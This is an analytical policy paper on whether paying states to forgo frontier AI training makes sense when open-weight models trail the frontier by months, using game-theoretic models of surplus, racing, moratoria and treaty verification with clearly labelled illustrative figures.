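# Paying states to forgo frontier AI training when open-weight models are only months behind

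## The bargain and the two effects of a small gap

Several proposals for the international control of artificial intelligence (AI) would reward states for not building the most capable AI systems. The rewards would be money, advanced chips, computing time, or use of the systems the states chose not to build. The idea comes from nuclear diplomacy, in which most countries renounced nuclear weapons and gained a claim to civilian nuclear technology. AI differs from nuclear weapons in that some developers publish very capable systems for anyone to download, and these free systems trail the best ones by months. A state that accepts the bargain therefore gives up little, which also raises doubt about whether its restraint is worth rewarding.

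### The terms of the trade

An AI model of the current kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. To train a model, a developer adjusts these numbers by running huge quantities of data through specialised chips. *Frontier training* means training a model meant to match or exceed the most capable models in existence, and it requires data centres that few companies can afford. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained weights anyone can download and run. A *closed model* stays on its developer's machines, and users reach it only through the developer's service. The developer of a closed model can raise its price or cut a country off, but nobody can recall open weights that thousands of people have already copied. Users of open weights still have to pay for the chips to run them.

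*The gap* is the number of months between a closed model first reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on releasing advanced models responsibly, describes open-weight models catching up within a few months, though the figure depends on the measure used.

The *payer* is the state or group that offers something in exchange for restraint, and the *recipient* is the state that accepts it and forgoes frontier training. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) sorts what a payer could offer into resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and a share of the financial proceeds. Recipients can spend money on anything. Chips are a problem because the same hardware can run a health service's software or train a competing model. Cloud computing time is easier to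 control because the payer can cut it off. Dennis and colleagues also give the basic reason a recipient might agree, which is that a lagging state may do better by cutting its own AI investment and taking the shared benefits than by entering a risky race, provided the promise is credible.

The model for this bargain is the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, first signed on 1 July 1968. Under Article II, states without nuclear weapons undertake not to make or acquire them. Article III obliges these states to accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nobody is diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. In return, Article IV gives all parties a right to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses, and Article VI commits every party to negotiate towards disarmament. A state may leave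 on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1967.

Writers on AI have followed this pattern closely. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, takes his name and idea from "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower offered to spread the benefits of nuclear technology while containing its dangers. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which states could import the most advanced chips in quantity only if they complied with an international agency's safeguards. Belfield's scheme asks states to accept supervision of training, a milder demand than forgoing frontier training, but it offers the same reward, access to chips. Some proposals are stricter,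 including the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

The United States came close to such a trade with its AI diffusion rule, which the Trump administration repealed in 2025. The rule aimed to keep the largest computing clusters at home and among close allies. It also offered American chips to other governments that adopted American technology standards and protections (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

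Schemes like this share the NPT's worst political problem. Belfield concedes that critics could attack a chips agreement, as they attack the NPT, for unfairly dividing the world into states that are allowed a dangerous capability and states that are not. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) records the same complaint against any arrangement run by a club of advanced states. Paying the states that forgo the capability partly answers this complaint.

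### Why a small gap cuts both ways

The nuclear analogy fails on price, because no government could download a working warhead a few months after the superpowers had built one. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Toner asks readers to imagine a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until anyone with a large plot of land had enough in the soil. AI is more like that, because the cost of matching any given level of performance falls fast once somebody has reached it, even though the cost of the best model keeps rising.

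Suppose a rich state of about forty million people is offered the bargain. It has good universities and enough public money for one serious attempt at a near-frontier model. Without the bargain, it would train a model that reached each level of capability three months after the leading closed models. If it accepts, it uses open-weight models instead. Its *forgone value* is what it loses by not training, after subtracting the money it saves and the value of the public models it can still use.

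With a gap of 24 months, the state would go from three months behind to 24, losing 21 months, but with a gap of five months it would lose only two. The table gives these changes dollar values, all invented for illustration. A month of capability is worth $1 billion to the recipient, keeping the recipient a month further back is worth $1.5 billion to the payer, not training saves $1 billion, and checking costs $3 billion whatever the gap.

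| Illustrative figures, $ billion | Gap of 24 months | Gap of 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| Capability the recipient gives up | 21 | 2 |
| Training cost it saves | 1 | 1 |
| Forgone value | 20 | 1 |
| Payer's gain from restraint | 31.5 | 3 |
| Cost of verification | 3 | 3 |
| Surplus | 8.5 | −1 |

The *surplus* is the payer's gain minus the recipient's forgone value and the cost of *verification*, which means checking whether the parties keep the agreement. A payment can leave both sides better off only if the surplus is positive. In the example, the small gap cuts the recipient's price by 95 per cent, from $20 billion to $1 billion, but the deal still fails because the payer's gain shrinks almost as fast and the cost of verification stays the same.

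A recipient that trained in secret without being caught would recover what it had given up, which is $1 billion if the gap is five months. The harm to the payer would be at most $3 billion, and checking for violations would cost just as much. The paradox is that the closer open-weight models come to the frontier, the more readily a state will promise not to train, and the less reason anyone seems to have to pay for that promise or check it.

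If training costs $3 billion instead of $1 billion, the recipient's forgone value at a five-month gap falls to minus $1 billion, so the recipient saves money by abstaining and would probably abstain unpaid. The surplus turns positive, but *additionality*, the extent to which a payment causes restraint that would not have happened without it, is zero. Dennis and colleagues raise a similar worry about sharing AI's benefits in general. They warn that sharing may be redundant because most of the world can already use freely downloadable models near the frontier.

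All of this assumes that a month is worth the same however large the gap, which several writers give reasons to doubt. On the recipient's side, the policy analyst Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that small differences in capability could matter a great deal once whole economies run on AI. Leicht's example is high-frequency trading, where firms invest enormous sums to gain microseconds. A ministry facing a flood of AI-written legal challenges, or a network under attack by near-frontier systems, might be in a similar position. Leicht also considers open weights an unreliable substitute, because the supply depends on foreign developers who may stop publishing. If that is right, the hypothetical state gives up its insurance against losing access as well as two months of capability.

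What the payer gains depends on the danger it fears. Toner separates policies aimed at the frontier, such as limiting how many actors can build the most advanced systems, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice engineer a pathogen. Against a fixed capability, one state's restraint achieves very little, since open-weight models will spread the capability within months. It can at most add to what Toner calls an "adaptation buffer", the interval in which societies prepare defences for a danger they can already see coming. A payer that wants fewer competitors at the frontier still benefits from the restraint when a free model is five months behind, so for that payer the paradox may be only apparent.

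### Three gaps that are easy to confuse

People use "months behind" to describe at least three different gaps. The example uses the gap between open-weight and closed models. This gap determines how much value a state gives up by not training, because a state that trains nothing can still use open-weight models.

Another gap is the one between states. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models around seven months ahead of Chinese ones and suggests that the incentives to sign may depend sensitively on that lead. Since Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models, the two gaps can be similar in size and easy to confuse, but they could diverge. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, China would be no further behind the United States, but the hypothetical recipient would have much less to fall back on.

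The gap between released and unreleased models is the hardest to see. Developers finish models before they sell them and hold some back, so any comparison that counts from public release understates how far open-weight models trail the best models in existence. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic unveiled its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, through a special programme, part of what ORF Middle East describes as a move towards state-mediated distribution. According to a commentary in Lawfare, some of the most serious future risks might come from models that companies deploy internally. A payer worried about the true frontier has more reason to care about the gap to unreleased models than a recipient that could only ever have bought what was on sale.

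A follower's lag can differ from the time it would need to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes the two in a model of two rival countries. In its illustrative scenario, the follower starts six months behind but needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped, because most of the follower's early progress comes from absorbing the leader's discoveries, and fewer of those remain to absorb as the gap closes.

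### Who would be paid

What a payment could achieve depends on how close the recipient already is to the frontier. In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues counted mainly the United States and China as states at the frontier. An agreement between those two would be a mutual pause, and open-weight models would do little to soften its effects, because American and Chinese companies build both the closed models that define the frontier and many of the open ones that follow. If both states stopped, the open models would soon have nothing to follow. This is an inference, but Gan's falling flow of discoveries is consistent with it.

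States at the other end have no near prospect of frontier training, so paying them to abstain would not change what they do. Helping them may be good development policy or may win their support for the rules, but it does not remove a competitor. Some governments have already chosen to abstain unprompted. According to a Ukrainian contribution to a Tony Blair Institute report, Ukraine based its national language model on Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, on the view that sovereignty lies in owning the adaptation rather than the underlying model.

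The states between them could approach the frontier if they spent enough, and the puzzle about payment and checking mainly concerns these states. Dennis and colleagues note that France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates have companies with frontier ambitions. *Against Comparative Advantage* adds Germany and Japan, which have announced plans for sovereign models. It defends such models as a fallback that should not be built to compete at the frontier.

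Sources disagree about whether middle powers could build frontier models. The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that a group of "bridge powers" could do so within a few years, though keeping up would probably take much more investment. Leicht thinks middle powers are exceedingly unlikely to get there on their own, and he estimated in an interview with Tom Reed that it would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years. If Leicht is right, a payer dealing with one such state would mostly be paying it to give up an attempt that would have fallen short anyway.

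A state that tries and fails to reach the frontier could still breach an agreement. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) find in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that most proposals set their limits by the amount of computation used in training. The thresholds they list for international control range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. A treaty with limits that low would forbid or regulate the hypothetical state's project even if its model never came near the frontier, so the state would be giving up more than the phrase "frontier training" suggests.

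Whether a small gap helps or ruins such a deal depends on four things. The first is how many months open-weight models trail closed ones, and at which tasks. The second is how much those months are worth, both to the state that would forgo them and to the payer that wants to keep that state from having them. The third is whether the gap will last. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo drawing on a June 2026 workshop held by Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance and the Carnegie Endowment, treats this as a central uncertainty: a handful of companies may pull away from everyone else, or open models may stay good enough for most purposes. The fourth is how much it would cost to detect secret training, compared with what a state could gain from it.

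## Formal models of when restraint is worth paying for

In the rich-state example, the deal was worth $8.5 billion at a gap of 24 months and lost $1 billion at a gap of five months. Finke lists what a formal treatment of such agreements would have to include, such as each state's beliefs about the risks and about its chances of reaching a given capability first, but discusses them only in words. A short formula explains the example and shows when a shrinking gap would help a deal instead of making it a loss.

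### The surplus as a formula

Let g be the gap in months. The recipient forgoes a value of v for each month of gap, or vg in all. The payer gains b for each month of gap, plus an amount B0 that would be the same at any gap. Verification costs M, which depends largely on how soon a state that cheated could profit from it. Then:

Surplus = B0 + (b − v)g − M

If the payer bears the cost of verification, any payment larger than vg and smaller than B0 + bg − M leaves both sides better off.

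The gap affects the surplus only through the difference between b and v. The surplus grows with the gap if a month is worth more to the payer than to the recipient, and shrinks if it is worth less. In both cases, the break-even gap is (M − B0)/(b − v).

The table gives one example of each kind, with invented figures in billions of dollars. The first payer fears only what the recipient could do with a better model. The second worries less about that, but would pay $3 billion to have one fewer state in the race.

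| Gap in months | Surplus if the payer fears the recipient's capability (b = 1.5, v = 1, B0 = 0, M = 1) | Surplus if the payer fears the race itself (b = 0.5, v = 1, B0 = 3, M = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 5 | −4 |

The first deal is worth making only if the gap is longer than two months, and the second only if it is shorter than four. At three months they are worth the same. If a strong new open-weight model then cut the gap to one month, the first deal would no longer be worth making, and the second would be worth three times as much as before. The rich state's bargain was of the first kind, with a break-even gap of seven months.

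The sign of b − v probably depends on relations between the two states, though this is an inference and nobody has measured it. Between enemies, b may well exceed v. Between allies, b could be close to zero, since an ally's better hospital software harms nobody. When two states compete for a fixed prize, whatever one gains the other loses, so b equals v and the b − v term is zero.

The straight line is a simplification. Leicht argues that the last few months of capability matter most. If so, v is highest when the gap is small, and the recipient's price falls more slowly than the formula implies.

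### What the payer gains at any gap

As the gap between open-weight models and the frontier approaches zero, the surplus approaches B0 − M, whatever b and v are. A deal is then still worth making if B0 exceeds M, the cost of checking it, but never if B0 is zero.

The simplest thing B0 could represent is a lower risk of accidents in training. If every frontier project might produce a system that its developers cannot control, and the damage would cross borders, then stopping one project removes the risk from that project, no matter how good the free models are. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model this with two rival states. Each state that does research may cause a failure in any period, and a failure harms both. When one state stops, the other avoids the failures its rival would have caused, however far apart the two are.

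B0 could also include the benefits of having fewer competitors and less pressure to hurry. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models companies that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Each company gains from arriving first but counts only its own share of the risk that its speed creates. In an illustrative calibration, three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months under a common rule on research effort. Adding companies makes each one race harder. If a state's programme counts as another competitor, paying it to stay out would slow the others and lower the risk for everyone.

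Two of Gan's other results suggest that this part of B0 may be modest. When one company alone slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gains much less safety than it would from a rule binding every company. And if all companies published their capability findings at once, none could get ahead, so they would all slow to the coordinated pace on their own. A payer would then have no racing pressure to offset. Real open-weight releases are far from this ideal because they come late and their developers keep some research private, but the result is still a reason to doubt that B0 is wholly independent of the gap.

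How much a payment could reduce rushing also depends on how dangerous the technology is. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can race, slow down or pause while safety research advances at a steady rate. The gap in their model is the difference in capability between the companies. Disaster becomes possible once the leading company's capability has advanced further than safety.

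The outcome depends on two cutoffs for the level of risk. The lower cutoff is (1 − s)(α − β) and the upper one is (1 − s)α, where s is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top development speed, α is the rate at which a company's profit grows with its own capability, and β is the rate at which its profit falls with its rival's capability. With α = 2, β = 1 and s = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below the lower cutoff, two equally capable companies cannot sustain a slower pace. Above the upper one, all-out racing by both is no longer stable, so some restraint occurs without payment. Between the cutoffs, either racing or a slower pace is possible, depending mostly on what each company expects the other to do. The model contains no payments, but it implies that a payer should expect to slow development mainly in this middle range.

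The argument for a small B0 assumes a payer that fears possession more than racing. *Who Does Withholding Delay? (2026)* analyses the related decision of whether to release a model's weights or control them. If a hostile state already has an adequate substitute, controlling one more model leaves that state's capability unchanged and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Control is then worthwhile only if it prevents enough other misuse to outweigh the defenders' loss. Toner's point about fixed capabilities rests on the same reasoning. For a payer that fears only such capabilities, B0 is close to zero.

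Both sides can agree on the gap, the recipient's costs and the price of inspections, and still disagree completely about the deal. Suppose a payer values avoiding a catastrophe at $100 trillion. If one fewer frontier programme lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, B0 is $10 billion. If it lowers it by 0.0001 percentage points, B0 is $100 million. These figures are invented, but no benchmark or budget could settle which is closer to the truth. When the gap is a few months, differences of this size outweigh everything else in the formula, so the dispute is mainly about B0.

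### Whether close rivals are the dangerous ones

The case for a large B0 rests partly on the belief that rivals neglect safety when they are nearly level. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the conditions under which this is true. In its model, the gap is the difference in research capability between two states. Each state divides its effort between performance and safety. The winner deploys the technology, and the risk of disaster depends on how much safety it gave up. *Enmity* ranges from just above zero to one and measures how bad it is to lose to a rival that deploys safely. *Decisiveness* measures how reliably a small lead in performance brings victory.

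When the better performer always wins and both states know each other's capabilities, the leader's chance of deploying safely equals the gap between their capabilities divided by enmity, up to a maximum of one. With enmity at 0.9, the leader can deploy with no risk of disaster if the gap is 0.9, but the risk is 50% if the gap is 0.45. If the gap is zero, neither state takes any safety precautions. When luck plays a larger part in who wins, sacrificing safety gives less advantage, so both states take more care, even in a close race.

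A payer that persuades a close rival to withdraw could therefore improve safety a lot, if small leads are decisive. It gains little by paying a state that would have finished far behind, because the leader would not have cut corners to beat that state.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, reach a conclusion less convenient for this argument. In their model, the gap between two states is a difference in technical knowledge about a single risky technology. Both states learn over time, and in each period they choose whether to deploy a version of the technology or wait until they understand it better. In one example, a state that deploys the most powerful version it can build has an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A state whose knowledge is one level higher can deploy an equally powerful version with a 1 per cent chance of disaster.

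A hostile laggard with a reasonable chance of winning gambles on the 11 per cent version instead of waiting to learn more, and it would become safer if it caught up. Whether a gap is more dangerous than a tie depends on enmity multiplied by the effectiveness of the laggard's technology. When the product is high, the gap is more dangerous. When it is moderate, the tie is more dangerous, because the laggard holds back until it catches up. When it is very low, nobody deploys the technology before mastering it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment (2026)* reports experimental evidence for the claim in its title.

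A state that stops training but can still deploy open-weight models a few months behind the frontier is a capable laggard. If it is also hostile, its position resembles the most dangerous one in the model, and B0 could be negative for the payer. A friendly recipient has no reason to gamble, so the danger largely disappears. This is an inference, since Stafford and colleagues do not discuss open-weight models, but it suggests that a payer should care more about which states it pays than about the size of the gap.

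### What a leader would offer a laggard

Stafford and Trager ask when a leader and a laggard can keep an agreement that nobody enforces. They measure the gap between the two states by how many more AI discoveries the leader has made. In each period, a state can pay for research, which may yield a discovery. Any discovery may be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that gives the first state to reach it a lasting benefit and does the other lasting harm.

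Under the bargain, the laggard gives up research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it hands over an older one, which keeps the gap constant. If either side breaks its promise, both go back to behaving as they would have without a deal.

In the main numerical example, the bargain works only when the gap is two discoveries. At a gap of one, the laggard would rather race, because it has a good chance of winning. At three or more, the leader expects to win anyway and keeps its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It occurs only when ordinary discoveries are moderately valuable and the stakes of the final breakthrough are high.

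Lowering the stakes also produces the paradox of cheap restraint. When Stafford and Trager cut the loser's cost from 4 to 1 per period, the laggard became willing to give up the race and the leader became unwilling to share, whatever the gap between them.

If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out even if the leader offers it nothing. If they are worth too much, the leader and the laggard can't reach a bargain, however large the gap between them.

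Stafford and Trager also explain why cash can fail where shared technology succeeds. A laggard that takes a lump sum can keep the money and carry on racing. Regular payments can fail because the gap widens while the laggard stands still. Once the leader is far enough ahead, the laggard's threat to resume racing is empty and the payments stop. The laggard can foresee this and would start racing shortly before that point. The leader can foresee that too and would stop paying sooner still, and so on backwards until neither side agrees to begin. Shared technology avoids the problem by keeping the laggard within reach of the leader. For some values of the model's parameters, however, cash is the only kind of deal that works. It fails mainly when discoveries come quickly but the final breakthrough is a long way off.

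The formal model leaves out open-weight models, which would change this bargain in two ways. First, they already give every state capabilities that trail the leader's by a roughly constant interval, whether or not the state shows restraint. A payer that wants to reward a state with technology must therefore offer something newer. Second, a state that stopped training would not fall steadily further behind, because it could resume from the open-weight models then available. Its threat to resume would remain credible, though only partly, since a state does not learn how to train the next model by downloading the current one. Cash payments would therefore be less likely to unravel.

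Stafford and Trager take the NPT as evidence for the Goldilocks effect. They argue that the superpowers promised civilian nuclear help because several states could soon have built weapons, and that most other states accepted because they were not too close to succeeding. Swango, a historian they cite, denies that the United States intended the treaty as such a trade.

### The price of a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every economically relevant field. Two states each choose once between racing and pausing. The gap between them is the frontrunner's overall advantage in developing superintelligence, which combines computing power, research progress and economic size and is not measured in units of time.

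A state that races gains speed but accepts a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys of AI researchers. A safe victory is worth 1, while the harm, C, from losing control of the technology can be many times larger and falls on both states.

For each state there is a threshold of C above which it prefers to pause. The threshold for a frontrunner whose rival is pausing is:

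C = W(1 − e^(−B))P / (1 − s) − 1

Here W is the advantage of winning over losing safely, from zero to one, and s is the 0.85 chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe. P is the frontrunner's chance of losing if both states make the same choice. B is how much racing improves a state's chances, and equals (1 − s) divided by the uncertainty about who will win. The laggard's threshold has the same form, with P replaced by the laggard's larger chance of losing. The table gives the thresholds calculated from the paper's formulas when the winner takes everything (W = 1) and uncertainty is low (0.1).

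| Cost of losing control above which a state pauses | States level | Frontrunner ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner, if the laggard pauses | 1.6 | Any cost |
| Laggard, if the frontrunner pauses | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Frontrunner, even if the laggard races | 8.9 | 1.4 |
| Laggard, even if the frontrunner races | 8.9 | 16.4 |

When the states are level and C is below 1.6, both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it trusts the other to do so, and above 8.9 both pause regardless. If one state has a lead of 0.2 and C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion", and a payment would have its most obvious use here.

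The model does not include payments, but its formulas imply a price. Suppose C = 2 and the lead is 0.2. If the frontrunner has paused, the laggard's expected payoff is 0.21 from racing and 0.12 from pausing, so a payment worth about 0.09 would be enough to stop it from racing. The frontrunner's expected payoff is 0.51 if the laggard races and 0.88 if the laggard pauses, a gain of 0.37, or about four times the payment.

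If the lead is 0.4 instead, the laggard's price falls to about 0.02 and the frontrunner's gain to 0.08. Verification costing 0.1 would leave a comfortable surplus at the smaller lead and a loss at the larger one. As in the rich state's bargain, restraint becomes cheap but unprofitable to buy, though here the reason is that the laggard is too far from the frontier rather than that free models are too close to it.

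These prices are probably too low for a state that forgoes frontier training altogether. In the model, a paused laggard keeps its original 12 per cent chance of winning safely. If it had to give up that chance, its price would rise to 0.21 and the frontrunner's gain to 0.49, so there would still be room for a deal. The model's other limits are harder to correct for. Each state chooses only once, the contest ends as soon as one of them succeeds, and there is no third state to replace the one that was paid. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more players would make a moratorium harder to sustain.

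### Paying states that would have abstained anyway

These calculations all assume that the recipient would have trained a model without the payment. A payer dealing with many states cannot be sure of that, and a small gap between frontier and open-weight models makes it less likely.

A larger gap can raise the price per state yet lower the cost of each averted programme. Suppose 20 states qualify for a payment. When the gap is small, each accepts $1 billion, but only two would have trained a frontier model, so the payer spends $20 billion to avert two programmes, or $10 billion for each. When the gap is larger, each state wants $4 billion, but ten would have trained, so the payer spends $80 billion to avert ten programmes, or $8 billion for each.

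The cost of averting one programme is the price per state divided by the share of recipients that would otherwise have trained. In this example, the smaller gap cuts the price to a quarter of its previous level but the share to a fifth, so averting one programme costs 25% more. A smaller gap lowers this cost only if the price falls proportionally more than the share, so a low price per state does not by itself show that restraint is cheap.

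Verification makes low additionality more expensive, because the payer has to check all 20 states to be sure of two. If a is the share that would have trained, and the others give up nothing by abstaining, the expected surplus per state is:

a[B0 + (b − v)g] − M

With a two-month gap, the payer from the earlier table who feared the race itself gains $1 billion per deal if every recipient would have trained without payment. It breaks even if only half would have, and loses $0.8 billion per deal if one in ten would have.

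The payer would do far better if it could identify the two serious states and pay only them, which would cost $2 billion. But a state that expects money for giving up a frontier programme has a reason to announce one. Payments for leaving forests standing have the same problem. The payer could demand evidence, such as a data centre under construction or a team already hired, but that would reward states for moving towards the frontier before promising to stay away from it.

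### Why a full list of signatories may mean little

Economists who study environmental treaties have known about a version of this problem since the 1990s. No third party can enforce a treaty between sovereign states, so every member must prefer staying in to leaving. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) finds that such treaties can attract many members, but mainly when full cooperation would improve little on what countries would do without a treaty.

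In a simplified example with 20 countries, each country's restraint costs it 2.5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. No country will act alone, but three acting together gain 0.5 each. A fourth member would do better to leave, because the other three would carry on without it, so the stable coalition has three members. The 20 countries then gain a total of 52.5, compared with 350 if all of them took part.

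If restraint costs 18.5 instead, cooperation is worthwhile only with at least 19 members. The agreement would collapse if any of the 19 left, so they all stay. The treaty is nearly universal and achieves almost all of the possible total gain, but that maximum is only 30.

A small gap between open-weight and frontier models adds a third possibility. If restraint cost less than 1, every country would abstain for its own benefit, so all 20 might sign a treaty that changed nothing. When free models make frontier training a poor investment, a long list of signatories may mean only that most of them never intended to train.

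*FAO's International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a chapter from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, raises the same suspicion about the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It cites a 1988 estimate by the US Environmental Protection Agency that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits. Taking the same measures alone would have cost the same and brought $1,373 billion in benefits. On those figures, the United States would have gained from acting without a treaty, and the chapter concludes that the protocol may have added little to what countries would have done anyway.

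Later research is less pessimistic. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) finds that coalitions can be large and can grow over time if members cooperate only partially. An AI agreement that limited training without banning it might attract more members for the same reason, though nobody has tested this.

Barrett's result also applies less to a bargain among a few states. FAO contrasts the ozone treaty with the four-party 1911 agreement on North Pacific fur seals. Canada and Japan stopped hunting seals at sea, and in return Russia and the United States gave them a share of the skins taken on land. If a violation went unremedied, any party could end the agreement, and all four would lose. The states that could plausibly approach the AI frontier are also few, which favours paying each one separately over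 offering a single reward to every country that signs.

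## Formal models of when restraint is worth verifying

The cost of verification, M in the surplus formula, depends on how likely checks must be to expose a violation. That required likelihood depends on what a state stands to gain and lose by cheating. A small gap between frontier and open-weight models can shrink both the gain and the loss, so it does not automatically make verification easier.

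### How good the checks must be

Game theorists have worked on this problem since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of inspections. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) introduces the problem with ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport. If a ticket costs €3 and the fine is €60 (invented figures), a passenger who cares only about money will buy a ticket when the chance of meeting an inspector is above one in twenty.

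A paid promise not to train works in the same way. A recipient that complies receives a payment, T. If it trains in secret and nobody notices, it keeps the payment and also gains G. If the checks expose it in time, it gets neither and suffers other penalties worth P. With a chance of detection q, cheating brings (1 − q)(T + G) − qP on average, while complying brings T. Cheating therefore does not pay if:

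q ≥ G / (G + T + P)

Avenhaus derives the same condition for arms control treaties, with T and P combined into a single sanction.

| Illustrative figures, $ billion | G | T | P | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gap, only the payment at stake | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Small gap, only the payment at stake | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Large gap, other penalties as well | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0.34 |
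| Small gap, other penalties as well | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0.09 |

In the first two rows, the gap shrinks but the required chance stays the same. A state that gives up little will accept a small payment, and then has little to lose by cheating. A small gap makes verification easier only if the state would also lose something that does not shrink with the gap, such as its supply of advanced chips or its trade with the payer.

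The prospect of losing the agreement could itself deter a country from cheating. In the game Gan solves in *Agreements Have a Clock*, two countries pause without payment, and a country that discovers cheating in time goes back to racing. Each country's payoff is 2.5 from a mutual pause, 3.2 from undetected cheating and 1.0 from a race. Compared with a mutual pause, a cheater gains 0.7 if undetected and loses 1.5 if caught, so a chance of detection of about 0.32 is enough to deter cheating.

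Deterring a violation takes less monitoring than preventing one. At that level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Cutting its chance of success to one in ten would take six times as much monitoring by Gan's formula, over three times what either country would pay for in the example.

A payer can also deter cheating by paying more. If the payment is three times the gain from cheating, the required chance of detection falls from 0.5 to 0.25, even without other penalties. That would cost an extra $20 billion at the large gap but only $2 billion at the small one, which may be cheaper than better inspections. Higher payments would also attract more states that never meant to train. Only money not yet paid counts towards T, so the deterrent weakens as the last instalment approaches.

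Penalties deter only if the payer is willing to impose them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, complains that Washington is typically reluctant to act on violations because it puts the arms control process first. If a payer acted on half of the violations it detected, the required chance of detection in the last row of the table would double to 0.18. If it acted on one in twenty, even certain detection would not deter. A small gap probably makes payers less willing to act, though this is an inference, because few governments would break with a partner over a secret model only two months better than one that anybody can download.

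False alarms are also a bigger problem when the gap is small. Avenhaus models them as a loss to honest states. Suppose the checks wrongly accuse an honest recipient one time in ten, and each accusation costs it $5 billion. With the other penalties included, the required chance of detection rises from 0.34 to 0.36 when the gap is large, and from 0.09 to 0.14 when it is small. When there is little to gain from cheating, a payer should prefer checks that miss some violations to checks that often accuse honest states.

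Avenhaus's model also shows why the payer should commit in advance to a level of inspection. If the recipient is honest, inspections bring only costs and false alarms, so the payer is tempted to skip them, which gives the recipient an incentive to cheat. The temptation to skip them is probably strongest when open-weight models are close behind the frontier and each violation would do the payer little harm.

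### What checking costs

Verification costs about the same whether a secret project would gain two months or two years, because somebody still has to keep a register of advanced chips and employ inspectors to visit data centres. If no other check gives enough assurance, the strict draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* requires inspectors, or another approved method, to confirm continually that switched-off chips stay off.

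Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent verification methods. Three rely on equipment: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that record things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. These last three need relatively little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. Until research improves the equipment, a determined state could probably get round it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful, because physical inspections of data centres can often replace technology that is not ready.

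Several weak detection methods may be enough together. Suppose each one independently has a 0.2 chance of exposing a secret project, a figure invented for illustration. One method would then satisfy the last row of the table, and two would reach the 0.34 required at the large gap. It would take four to reach the 0.5 required when only the payment is at stake.

There are few estimates of what all this would cost. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) ranks 28 mechanisms by priority, but the ranking rests on an informal assessment of costs and benefits. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives some figures in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). The group's Plan A would have the United States and China slow AI development under mutual inspection. Kokotajlo puts the initial hardware at single-digit billions of dollars, and the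 addition to the cost of each new data centre at perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent.

If that is roughly right, starting a system costs far more than extending it to one more state. For a $10 billion data centre, the extra hardware would cost $10 million to $100 million. When verification cost $3 billion and the gap was five months, the rich state's bargain fell $1 billion short. If the great powers had already built a system for their own purposes, the same bargain could have a surplus of well over $1 billion, even after paying for inspectors. This is an inference, since Kokotajlo's figures are for a deal between the great powers.

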